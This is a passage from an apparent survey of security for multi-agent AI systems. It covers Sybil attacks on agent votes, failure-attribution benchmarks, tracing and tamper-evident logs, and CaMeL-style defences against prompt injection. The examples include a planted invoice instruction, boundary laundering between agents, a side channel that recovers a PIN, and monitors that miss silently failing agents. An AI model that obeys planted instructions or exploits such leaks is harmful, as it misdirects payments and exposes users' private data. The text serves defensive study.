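| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed scores were much worse than no defence against an attacker that games the grading, because the honest agents had been told to trust the attacker. Yu et al. (2008) warned in *SybilGuard* that reputation systems have the same weakness, since a fake identity can behave well at first and attack later. Also grading a random 20% of the later questions undid much of the damage, but three of the five models remained more vulnerable than with no scores. The method also requires questions with known answers and an owner whom everyone accepts as the grader.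 A company can provide both for its own team of agents, but an open network may have neither.

### Who gets a vote

Lamport and colleagues assume that the receiver of a message knows who sent it, and their bound counts each general once. A Sybil attack, in which one attacker registers many fake agents, breaks this assumption. A group with *h* honest agents can tolerate at most (*h* − 1)/2 malicious ones. With 100 honest agents, an attacker who registers 50 fake ones exceeds the bound, and one who registers 101 has a majority. The fake auditors on Microsoft's platform needed only three accounts, and Moltbook had about 88 accounts per owner.

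Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a network without a central authority can't rule out one party posing as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. One is that all parties have similar resources. A network can require a heavy computation from every identity, but a party with a hundred times the computing power can then support a hundred identities. Another is that the network tests all identities at the same time. Otherwise, one machine can pass the tests one after another under different names.

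Making identities costly can still make an attack unprofitable. Suppose 100 honest agents vote on a decision that would earn an attacker 10,000 euros. If each identity costs 1 euro, the attacker can break the bound with 50 identities for 50 euros. For the attack to cost 10,000 euros, the price of an identity would have to be 200 euros, and the honest agents would have to pay it too. A refundable deposit is easier on them, but it deters an attacker only if the network can detect the attack and keep the money.

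Alternatively, a trusted authority can certify identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes this as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. The authority must ensure that each party gets exactly one identity, but the survey notes that Douceur offers no method for this. Checking passports or company registers might work for principals. Agents are harder to limit this way because one principal may have good reasons to run hundreds of them, so a network should probably count votes per principal.

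A vote needs independent voters as well as legitimate ones, and certification establishes only legitimacy. If nine certified companies all run their agents on the same model and those agents read the same web page, their nine votes provide little more information than one.

### What a shared ledger can settle

Some researchers propose using a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of and update by agreement, to build trust between agents. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) review these proposals in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*. The ledger could record agents' identities and credentials, the authority their principals have delegated, the origin of data, and payments. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on the ledger, could enforce spending limits.

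Maintaining a ledger is a more natural use of Byzantine fault tolerance than having language models negotiate, because the computers that maintain it run a fixed protocol and only have to agree on which entries exist and in what order. Several companies could, for example, use a ledger to keep a running total of the hotel agent's spending without any of them controlling it.

But the ledger shows only what was recorded. If a planted review deceives the hotel agent, the agent will sign a genuine entry for the worse room, and every copy of the ledger will preserve it. Zhu and colleagues concede that a blockchain cannot determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct, whether information is true or whether a tool call is safe. They present it as a shared trust layer that must work alongside other security measures.

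Douceur's result also applies to blockchains. Public blockchains typically tie votes to computing power or to money at stake, which makes fake identities useless but gives rich parties more influence. Private ones admit only approved members, so they depend on whoever approves them. Blockchains are also a poor place for private data such as passport numbers or medical schedules, because their records are shared and lasting.

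Within one company, an ordinary database with protected logs does the same job as a shared ledger more cheaply. A ledger becomes useful when companies that do not trust one another may later dispute what their agents agreed. If the travel agent's owner says the limit was 200 euros and the booking company says it was 500, a signed entry that both companies hold can settle the dispute.

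## Tracing a failure through a chain of agents

A signed entry can establish what two companies agreed to, but it doesn't show which agent went wrong when a team of agents produces a bad result. Finding that agent requires records that connect the agents' actions, and a person or program to interpret them. Most research so far has tested the interpretation, using existing logs.

### Who caused the failure, and when

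The standard test is Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these logs, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and 126 come from systems assembled by an algorithm. Experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error.

To decide whether step *i* is decisive, imagine correcting it and letting the run continue from there. The benchmark's answer is the earliest step that would have saved the run:

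*d* = min { *i* : correcting step *i* turns the failure into a success }

The step that causes a failure is often not the step where the failure becomes visible. If a search agent opens the wrong year's report and a writing agent copies a figure from it, the search agent made the error. The experts' labels of which step caused each failure rest on their judgement, since nobody reran the tasks with the errors corrected.

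The best methods in the original tests identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Two approaches from 2026 do better by reorganising the log before a model judges it. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) work backwards from the wrong answer to the steps that fed into it, and also look for loops in which agents keep retrying without progress. A model then judges which of at most four candidate steps, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) have one agent turn the log into a graph of which agents used whose output. A second agent navigates the graph and opens the original log where necessary.

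| Method | Agent, hand-designed teams | Step, hand-designed teams | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log given to GPT-4o | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Whole log given to Claude Opus 5 | 50.0% | 22.4% | 67.2% | 46.4% |
| Bakish and colleagues, with Claude Opus 5 | 63.8% | 29.3% | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

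GPT-4o did worse than random guessing at finding the step that caused the failure in the generated teams' logs. Much of the improvement on those logs comes from changing the model, although Liao and colleagues reach 50% with GPT-4o. They claim the best step accuracy on both parts of the benchmark, but Bakish and colleagues had already reported 55.2% on the generated teams' logs in August. On the hand-designed team's logs, which run to 130 steps, Liao and colleagues lead by two logs out of 58.

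Bakish and colleagues come within three steps of the correct step in 84% of the generated teams' logs. This is less useful than it sounds, because those logs average only nine steps, so a seven-step window covers most of a typical log.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures for the hand-designed team without reorganising. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82.1% of the time, and Opus 4.8 named the right step 39.3% of the time. However, these percentages are consistent with a sample of only 28 logs. Those logs average 29 steps, while half the logs in the full set have 33 or more.

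Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the generated teams' logs, compared with 14.3% for the best way of asking the model directly. The activations may contain information about the error that the model's answers leave out. But the classifier was trained on labelled logs of the same kind, so some of its accuracy may come from learning where errors tend to fall.

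### How much the scores mean

Other benchmarks give that suspicion some support. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their customer-service runs. When they replayed the runs, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent had given up, and the label was placed at the end by convention. On the confirmed failures, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

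*Who&When Pro* (2026), a much larger successor, avoids having to judge afterwards what caused a failure. It replays a successful run up to a chosen step and inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps the result only if the run then fails, so the cause of each of its 12,326 failures is known. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.4% step accuracy for Qwen3.8-Max on this benchmark, and 69.4% agent accuracy for its own system. These figures are far better than those for natural failures, but inserting an error can leave clues to its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the benchmark no reasoning remained after the inserted error, so picking the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

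A more basic problem is that Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with each agent's full input, the tool logs and the system's configuration. With all of this information, their method identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and configuration, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the method rerun parts of the failed run raised step accuracy to 33%. Su and colleagues have since reported 70.8% for the agent and 38.4% for the step on TraceElephant, with different systems.

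Which agent is blamed also depends on the convention used. If one agent invents a fact and a checking agent misses it, the first agent is at fault under Who&When's rule, because correcting its mistake would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run was recoverable until the checker missed the error. Their annotators agreed fairly well on which agent was at fault, but less well on which step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows several defensible answers for one failure.

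The best current systems can shorten a developer's search, but nobody should assign liability based on their output alone. An attack would probably be harder to trace than these accidental failures, because the attacker's text ends up in the log and may mislead the model searching it for the attacker.

### How tracing connects the records

Engineers of large web services have long faced a simpler version of this problem. One click in an online shop can set off calls to dozens of programs, each with its own log, and any of those programs could be slowing the page.

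Distributed tracing links these logs. The first program to handle the click generates a long random number, the trace identifier, and every program that works on the request writes that number into its records. Each piece of work, such as a database query, gets its own record, called a span. A span has a name, a start and end time, an identifier, and the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it. When one program calls another, it puts the trace identifier and its current span identifier into the message's header, and the receiver records that span as the parent of its own work. An investigator can then follow the parents back from any span to the original click.

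Timestamps can't replace the parent links, because clocks on different machines disagree. If one machine's clock runs two seconds slow, its log may show a message arriving before anyone sent it. Leslie Lamport, one of the authors of the Byzantine generals paper, defined an order in 1978 that needs no clocks. Event *x* comes before event *y*, written *x* → *y*, in any of these cases:

- One program did *x* and then *y*.
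- *x* is the sending of a message and *y* is its receipt.
- There is an event *z* with *x* → *z* and *z* → *y*.

If there is no such path from *x* to *y*, *x* can't have influenced *y* through the recorded messages. An investigator can therefore rule out any agent with no path to the leak, unless that agent may have used an unrecorded channel.

Agents often use such channels. One agent writes a forum post or a shared file, and another reads it hours later without receiving any message. To keep the order complete, the platform has to store the writer's span identifier with the post or file, and the reader's software has to record that identifier every time the reader opens it.

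### What OpenTelemetry records about agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats and software for tracing. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for what a span contains, so that one company's tools can read another's traces. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover operations such as creating an agent, calling one and running a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover calls to the language model itself. A trace can show that a purchasing agent called a particular model, that the model's output included a call to a price-search tool, and that the search took four seconds. Standard fields record the names and identifiers of agents, the tools they used and the number of tokens. Recording the text of prompts and answers is optional, because the text can contain private data.

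The conventions are still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 reorganised how spans store conversations, and version 1.39 added conventions for MCP. Version 1.41 separated calls to agents that run elsewhere from calls to agents inside the same program. As of May 2026, the conventions still had the status "Development", so fields can change and break the tools that depend on them. A company can use the conventions now but should expect to update its software.

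A common format also does nothing by itself to keep a chain together. Every program along the way has to forward the identifiers.

### A worked trace

Suppose agent B holds its owner's medical schedule. Agent A asks agent C for help with a plausible errand, C writes its own request to B, and C passes B's answer back to A. The relay attack on Microsoft's platform followed this pattern. B's owner later discovers the leak and wants to know who started it.

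| Event | Whose software records it | Span | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends its request to C | A's | a1 | None |
| C receives the request and works on it | C's | c1 | a1 |
| C's model writes a new request | C's | c2 | c1 |
| C sends the new request to B | C's | c3 | c1 |
| B receives the request and answers it | B's | b1 | c3 |

Span c3 stays open until B's answer arrives, and a1 stays open until C's reply reaches A, so the answer's return needs no further spans. Starting from the leak, B's owner follows the parent links from b1 to c3, then to c1, and finally to a1. Since a1 has no parent, the recorded chain began with A.

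The identifiers show the route but don't prove the case. The investigator also needs several other records:

- A's signature on the first message, or a log of the authenticated connection it came through. Anyone can copy an identifier into a message and make another agent look responsible.
- The full input of C's model when it wrote to B. It should contain A's request, but C may have taken the idea from a web page instead.
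- B's answer and the data that B read to write it.
- C's reply to A. Without it, the schedule may have gone no further than C.
- A's own input before a1, which would show whether someone had deceived A in turn.

If C's software doesn't carry the identifier forward, the request to B starts a new trace and c3 has no parent. B's owner can follow b1 to c3 but no further, so C looks like the origin. Searching C's log for the words that B received won't lead to A's message, because C rewrote the request. Timing helps only a little, because if C was working for twelve agents at that moment, any of them could have sent the original request.

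The software around C can prevent this break. It tracks which request C is working on when it calls the model, so it can attach the identifier to any message the model produces, regardless of wording. Asking the model to copy the identifier would be much less reliable, because the model might leave it out or follow planted instructions to write a different one.

Memory makes tracing harder. C may save a note about A's request and contact B an hour later, when a timer wakes it. The software then has to store the identifier with the note and restore it when C reads the note. C may also combine notes from five agents into one message. An OpenTelemetry span can link to several others, so c3 could point to all five requests, but the trace would then contain five possible origins.

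Choosing among them means examining what each agent did with what it received. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly reports that the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. A trace leads back to the program, although its output was correct. Guo and colleagues therefore have a model check selected handoffs for whether the receiver used its source faithfully. Telling the model only which steps depended on which gave mixed results. Adding the findings from these checks improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of logs. The gain is small, but it fits the idea that a trace is more useful for finding which steps to examine than for assigning blame.

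### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

C's owner keeps two of the three links between B and A and may be liable for what C did, so it has a reason to edit its log after the leak.

Web security had a similar problem with certificates, the files browsers use to check a website's identity. In 2011, an intruder broke into the Dutch certificate issuer DigiNotar and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Outsiders had no list of what the company had issued. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, in which issuers submit certificates to public logs that anyone can search. The major browsers now reject certificates without evidence that they were submitted to these logs.

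The logs rely on a hash function, which turns any data into a short, fixed-length value. Changing the data changes the value, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same one. Take a log with four entries whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄. The operator combines them in pairs until one value, the root, remains:

*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)

root = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

The operator signs the root and publishes it. To prove later that the third entry was in the log, the operator hands over the entry together with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. Anyone can then recompute the root and compare it with the published one. If the operator has changed even one letter of the entry, the two won't match. The proof needs about log₂ *n* hashes for a log with *n* entries, or about 20 for a million entries. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, with new ones only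 at the end.

A dishonest operator could still show one root to A's owner and a different one to B's owner. The owners can catch this by comparing the signed roots they received, because two different roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated.

C's owner could publish a root every minute and keep the entries private. The published roots would stop the owner from changing or deleting old entries unnoticed, except those added since the latest root. The owner should add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who suspects that a message was "yes" could hash that word and check.

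Like a shared ledger, such a log contains only what C's software recorded. If the software never logged A's request, the log will still be consistent. Signed receipts partly solve this problem. If C's software has to sign a receipt for every request, A's owner has evidence that C received A's request even if C's log omits it. But A's owner may be the attacker and withhold the receipt, and two owners who both leave a message out can hide it from everyone else.

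### Who may read the records

If three companies own A, B and C, none of them can follow the whole chain alone. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues point out in *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) that A2A doesn't pass along the original requester's identity, so B knows only that C called it. If the companies kept a verified record of delegation, it would also name A. Otherwise, B's owner has to ask C's owner, who may refuse, may have deleted the records or may never have made any.

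It seems more practical for the companies to keep their own records and agree in advance on when to release them than to send them all to a central service. After a leak, B's owner would present the trace identifier, and the other companies would release only the spans that carry it. A central service would make tracing easy, but it would see who does business with whom and would be an obvious target for thieves.

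They could release even those in two stages. The first would contain only the identifiers, times and agent names, which are enough for B's owner to follow b1 back to a1 and find A without reading any messages. In the second, an independent investigator could open the one input that shows what A asked C to do. The roots that C's owner published before the leak would let the investigator check that this input is the original.

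The contents need the stronger protection, because a log that records a leak also holds a copy of the leaked data. In the example, the medical schedule would be in B's log, C's log and probably A's. Encrypting the contents separately, with a key that the investigator has to request, would stop ordinary staff from browsing them. The owners should also delete the contents once nobody is likely to need them. The hash can stay in the log, since it reveals practically nothing without the contents and their random number.

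Records of which agents contact each other can be sensitive even without the contents of their messages. An agent that contacts a cancer clinic every Tuesday reveals something about its principal. Using a new random trace identifier for each request makes these contacts harder to link, but a lasting agent identifier undoes much of that protection. A network that can hold agents accountable therefore always gives up some privacy.

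### From proposals to working systems

Much of this was still hypothetical in 2024, when *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, considered three measures. Agent identifiers would show others that they were dealing with an agent, and could include which system it ran on and who was responsible for it. Activity logs would record what agents did so that someone could investigate afterwards. Real-time monitoring would flag harmful behaviour early enough to stop it. The paper also warned that these measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power in whoever monitors the agents. The measures would be particularly difficult to apply to agents that people run on their own machines, and the paper looked at whether the companies that supply computing power and tools could help.

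Parts of each measure now exist. A2A's Agent Cards are a basic form of identifier, and OpenTelemetry provides a format for activity logs. But Lotfi and colleagues find that identifiers, logs and monitoring are still neither standard across the industry nor mandatory. They also say that auditing agents could be easier than auditing the office work they replace, because agents can produce structured records of everything they do, which people rarely manage.

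Real-time monitoring is the least settled part of tracing failures. An agent may make thousands of tool calls while a person reviews a handful, so another program has to do most of the monitoring. Naagarajan and Streif tested monitors on agents that fail silently, by stopping early and answering as if nothing had gone wrong. A language model that read the transcripts labelled 99% of the runs as failures, and its confidence scores separated failed runs from successful ones no better than chance. A monitor that compared the agent's internal activations with those from successful runs outperformed it. Given one failed run and one successful run, it rated the failed one as more suspicious about 79% of the time, but this fell to 62% when the researchers kept only failures without tool errors. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which most companies that rent a model don't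 have.

When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alerts can be false. Suppose a monitor catches half of all failures and also flags 10% of good runs. If 10 runs in 1,000 fail, it flags 5 failures and 99 good runs, so fewer than one alert in twenty is real. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs a person should review first, not to replace the review.

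Official guidance hasn't settled these matters either. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4, describes gaps and barriers but doesn't set a standard. It lists basic questions as open, including how often to monitor, whether to monitor risky systems more closely, how monitoring relates to auditing, and how to combine automated checks with human ones. Even if these questions are answered, complete message records may still not reveal coordination between agents.

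## CaMeL: limiting what a deceived agent can do

Traces and monitors mostly help after an agent has gone wrong. A designer can also assume from the start that some agent will be deceived, as David C advises, and limit what that agent can do.

Designers of shared computers faced a similar problem half a century ago, because any user's program might be faulty or hostile. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, summarised what they had learned. The paper's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles, of which these apply most directly to agents:

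- Least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions it needs, limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a permission.
- Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it.
- Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object.

Fail-safe defaults matter because they make mistakes easier to notice. A gap in a list of permitted actions makes the system refuse something legitimate, and a user complains, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden actions allows something harmful, perhaps without anyone noticing. Software that searches incoming text for malicious instructions has the second weakness, because it lets through whatever it doesn't recognise.

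*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) translates the principles into permissions for each tool, limits on the tool's arguments, user confirmations and sandboxes. For example, a read-only search tool can safely take in any web page, while an email tool might accept only addresses that came from the user. To enforce the email rule, the system must record where each address came from, which ordinary permissions don't do.

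Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of control "putting strings on information". Their example was a taxpayer who shares income data with an adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing it to a mailing-list company. ADEPT, an early system, gave every new file the highest secrecy level of any data used to create it. Engineers now call the general technique information-flow control. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding it to least privilege, because a permission only determines whether an agent may use a tool.

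Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as a separation that lets no information or control pass between compartments, which would make a network of agents useless. Confinement is looser. It lets a borrowed program read data but prevents the program from releasing them. CaMeL confines a language model, while operators can partly confine an agent's tools with containers, narrow credentials and blocked outgoing connections. Lotfi and colleagues describe these controls on tools as largely inherited from conventional security.

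### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. It builds on a design with two language models that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the system handles a request:

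1. A language model, the planner, receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that sets out which tools to call and how to use their results. The planner never receives the contents of an email, document or web page.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It calls the tools and stores their results as variables.
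3. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second language model, the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address, in the format that the program specifies.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
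5. Before each tool call, a short function called a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels. It then allows the call, refuses it or has the user decide.

Willison's original design had the two models but no labels. Untrusted text could not add an action to the plan, but it could change the data that a planned action used. For example, if a user asked the agent to send Bob a document, an attacker could replace Bob's address. CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to stop such attacks.

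### An invoice with a false payee

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electrician's invoice stored in a shared folder. An attacker with access to the folder has replaced the account number on the invoice and added an instruction to email the user's bank statements to a stranger. The planner's program reads the invoice, has the quarantined model extract the account number and the amount, and sends the money.

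| Value | Source on its label | Could the attacker have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the file | User's request | No |
| Text of the invoice | Shared folder | Yes |
| Account number | Shared folder, through the quarantined model | Yes |
| Amount | Shared folder, through the quarantined model | Yes |

The instruction about the bank statements has no effect because the planner never receives it, the quarantined model can't send email, and the program has no step that sends email.

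The false account number gets further. The quarantined model extracts it correctly, since it is the number on the invoice, and the program passes it to the payment tool. The policy then finds that the number came from the shared folder. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, write a suitable rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

AG(send money ⇒ ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted))

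AG means "at every point of every possible run", and a value is tainted if untrusted data may have influenced it. The program may therefore send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted, so the policy blocks this payment.

The policy would also block payment of the genuine invoice, because the genuine account number would carry the same label. To pay real invoices, the user could keep a list of approved payees, and the program could look up the electrician's account number there. The attacker could then change only the amount, which a spending limit can cap. The system could also ask the user to approve the payment, but this helps only if the user checks the account number against a source other than the invoice.

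### What the protection costs

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such defences, has 97 tasks in simulated workspace, Slack, banking and travel environments, and combines them with attackers' goals to produce 949 security tests. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues compared several defences for an agent running on GPT-4o in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They used CaMeL's published results because they could not fully reproduce them. The filter in the table is their own defence, a language model that removes suspicious instructions from every tool's output.

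| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Filter on tool outputs | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but also prevented the agent from completing about a third of the tasks it could complete undefended. Under attack, the agent with CaMeL completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, which the injections often diverted.

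The filter also stopped every attack and let the agent complete more tasks than CaMeL did, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. Tests with fixed attacks overstate protection because a real attacker can keep changing an attack until it works. The filter is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so a new wording might deceive it, whereas CaMeL refuses the false payee however the invoice is worded. Willison prefers designs like CaMeL because a defence that stops 99% of attacks leaves an attacker free to search for the remaining 1%.

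Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens as normal and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Output can grow far more when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In the tests reported in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), input rose from 1.8 million to 3.0 million tokens and output from about 13,000 to 456,000. The planner had to write long programs that anticipated every situation it might meet. Some of the increase may come from allowing the defended runs up to five attempts at each task.

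In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies switched on and off. With the policies off, it completed 67% of the runs using GPT-5.2 and 71% using MiMo-v2.5. With them on, it completed 37.5% using either model.

The policies stopped few additional attacks. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without the policies and in none of 588 with them. Most of the protection on this benchmark therefore came from keeping untrusted text away from the planner. In about two thirds of the test cases, the attack needed a tool call that the user's task would never include. The policies matter for cases like the invoice, where the plan already contains the action the attacker wants.

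### Attacks outside the guarantee

If the user had said, "Do whatever the invoice tells you," sending money to the account it names would be what the user requested. AgentDojo includes a similar case, in which the user asks the agent to make a payment according to a file and the attacker replaces the file. Debenedetti and colleagues say CaMeL is not meant to stop this attack. Garby and colleagues expect any defence based on information flow to have the same limit, because stopping such an attack would require judging what the text means.

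Some of the successful attacks on CaMeL without policies had a related cause. When asked to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. This let the attacker's text determine the actions again, even though the planner had never read it.

CaMeL also doesn't check whether information is true. A planted hotel review can still appear in a summary of reviews, and the user may book the hotel because of it. Untrusted data can also determine which of the branches written by the planner a program follows. If the plan is to book hotel A when its reviews are good and hotel B otherwise, a false review can change which hotel the agent books.

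Other gaps come from the way CaMeL tracks labels. For example, a variable might start as "yes" and change to "no" only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the variable is never labeled secret. But its value still reveals that the balance is high, and a policy would let the program send it out.

Garby and colleagues found another leak in the code that restarts a failed program. Whether a policy refuses a call can depend on a secret, and the restarting code does not track that dependence, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about the secret. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 answers are enough to find it (2¹⁴ = 16,384).

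These are fixable implementation flaws, but they illustrate another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a protection mechanism should be as small and simple as possible. An interpreter for even part of Python is large and complex. Garby and colleagues instead designed a small language for agents and used a proof checker to verify that its labels track influence correctly.

### When one protected agent instructs another

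CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested whether it still holds when an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent each run CaMeL. They used no policies, so the test covered only whether untrusted text could change the agents' actions. A user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and an attacker had planted an instruction in the database.

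The planners of the database agent and the orchestrator never received the planted text, so their programs did not change. The orchestrator's program put the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats messages from the orchestrator as its user's request, so its planner read the attacker's instruction as trusted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

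Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. They prove that the weakness exists in any hierarchy of agents where some tool returns untrusted data and an agent can include a tool's result in an instruction to another agent. In such a hierarchy, some user request will make the agent pass on untrusted data, and the attacker's text can then shape the second agent's plan.

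Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planner reads only the instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output. Data from tools travel in the variables and keep their labels. For example, the orchestrator can tell the notification agent to send "the provided content" to a colleague without the notification agent's planner reading that content. An interpreter enforces the split, so security doesn't depend on the orchestrator's model following it.

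On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tests on average across five models without CaMeL. Running CaMeL separately in every agent lowered this to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL lowered it to zero. All the attacks that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The 0.2% probably understates the problem, since the attackers' goals come from a benchmark for single agents. CaMeL in each agent did stop the *OMNI-LEAK* attack in all five trials, because that attack must make the database agent run a new query.

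On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in every agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Stronger models also resist more attacks on their own, which weakens the case for accepting these drawbacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4% for these attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested.

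Multi-CaMeL works only for hierarchies, where each agent takes instructions from one parent. On a forum or in a group of equals, there may be no single user whose request counts as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest a more general rule: "crossing an agent boundary must not implicitly upgrade the trust of information." *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) applies a similar rule with a control layer that carries labels from one agent's context into another's. The layer blocked a critical action prompted by an untrusted message, but it does not cover messages that bypass it.

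### Four defences on a six-agent system

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild an agent around its interpreter. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) instead added four defences to an existing design. Their system analysed financial documents with an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Before they added the defences, the system relied on written instructions to reject unauthorised requests. They tried 14 types of attack, with 50 versions of each.

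The first defence signs every message between agents and attaches a record of its origin. The second cleans messages at each agent's boundary by checking their format and length and looking for instructions. The third limits each agent to the tools its role requires. The fourth watches for unusual patterns of communication.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The last column averages the four categories, weighted by the number of attack types in each.

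| Defence | From the user | Through tool outputs | Between agents | Through the orchestrator | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Cleaning at boundaries | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Role-limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
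| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together reduced successful injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. Their category figures give 3.2%, and they do not explain the difference. Either way, the combination did much better than any single defence, because each defence works mainly against different attacks.

Role-limited tools lowered the overall rate least but may be the most dependable of the four. They stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, and they don't need to detect an attack to do this. A deceived agent can still misuse the tools it has.

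The result for signed messages is harder to explain, because a deceived agent still has valid credentials. In one of the attacks between agents, a compromised agent plants instructions in its own output. Signatures alone should not stop that attack, so the record of origin may have contributed to the result. It is also odd that attacks between agents still succeeded 31% of the time when every message between them was cleaned.

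The study tested three old models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reports the highest success rate among them for each attack type. Paul and Nandy revised failed attacks to get past the written instructions, but they used a fixed set of attacks to test the four defences. They cite a review in which attackers who adapted to a defence succeeded more than 85% of the time.

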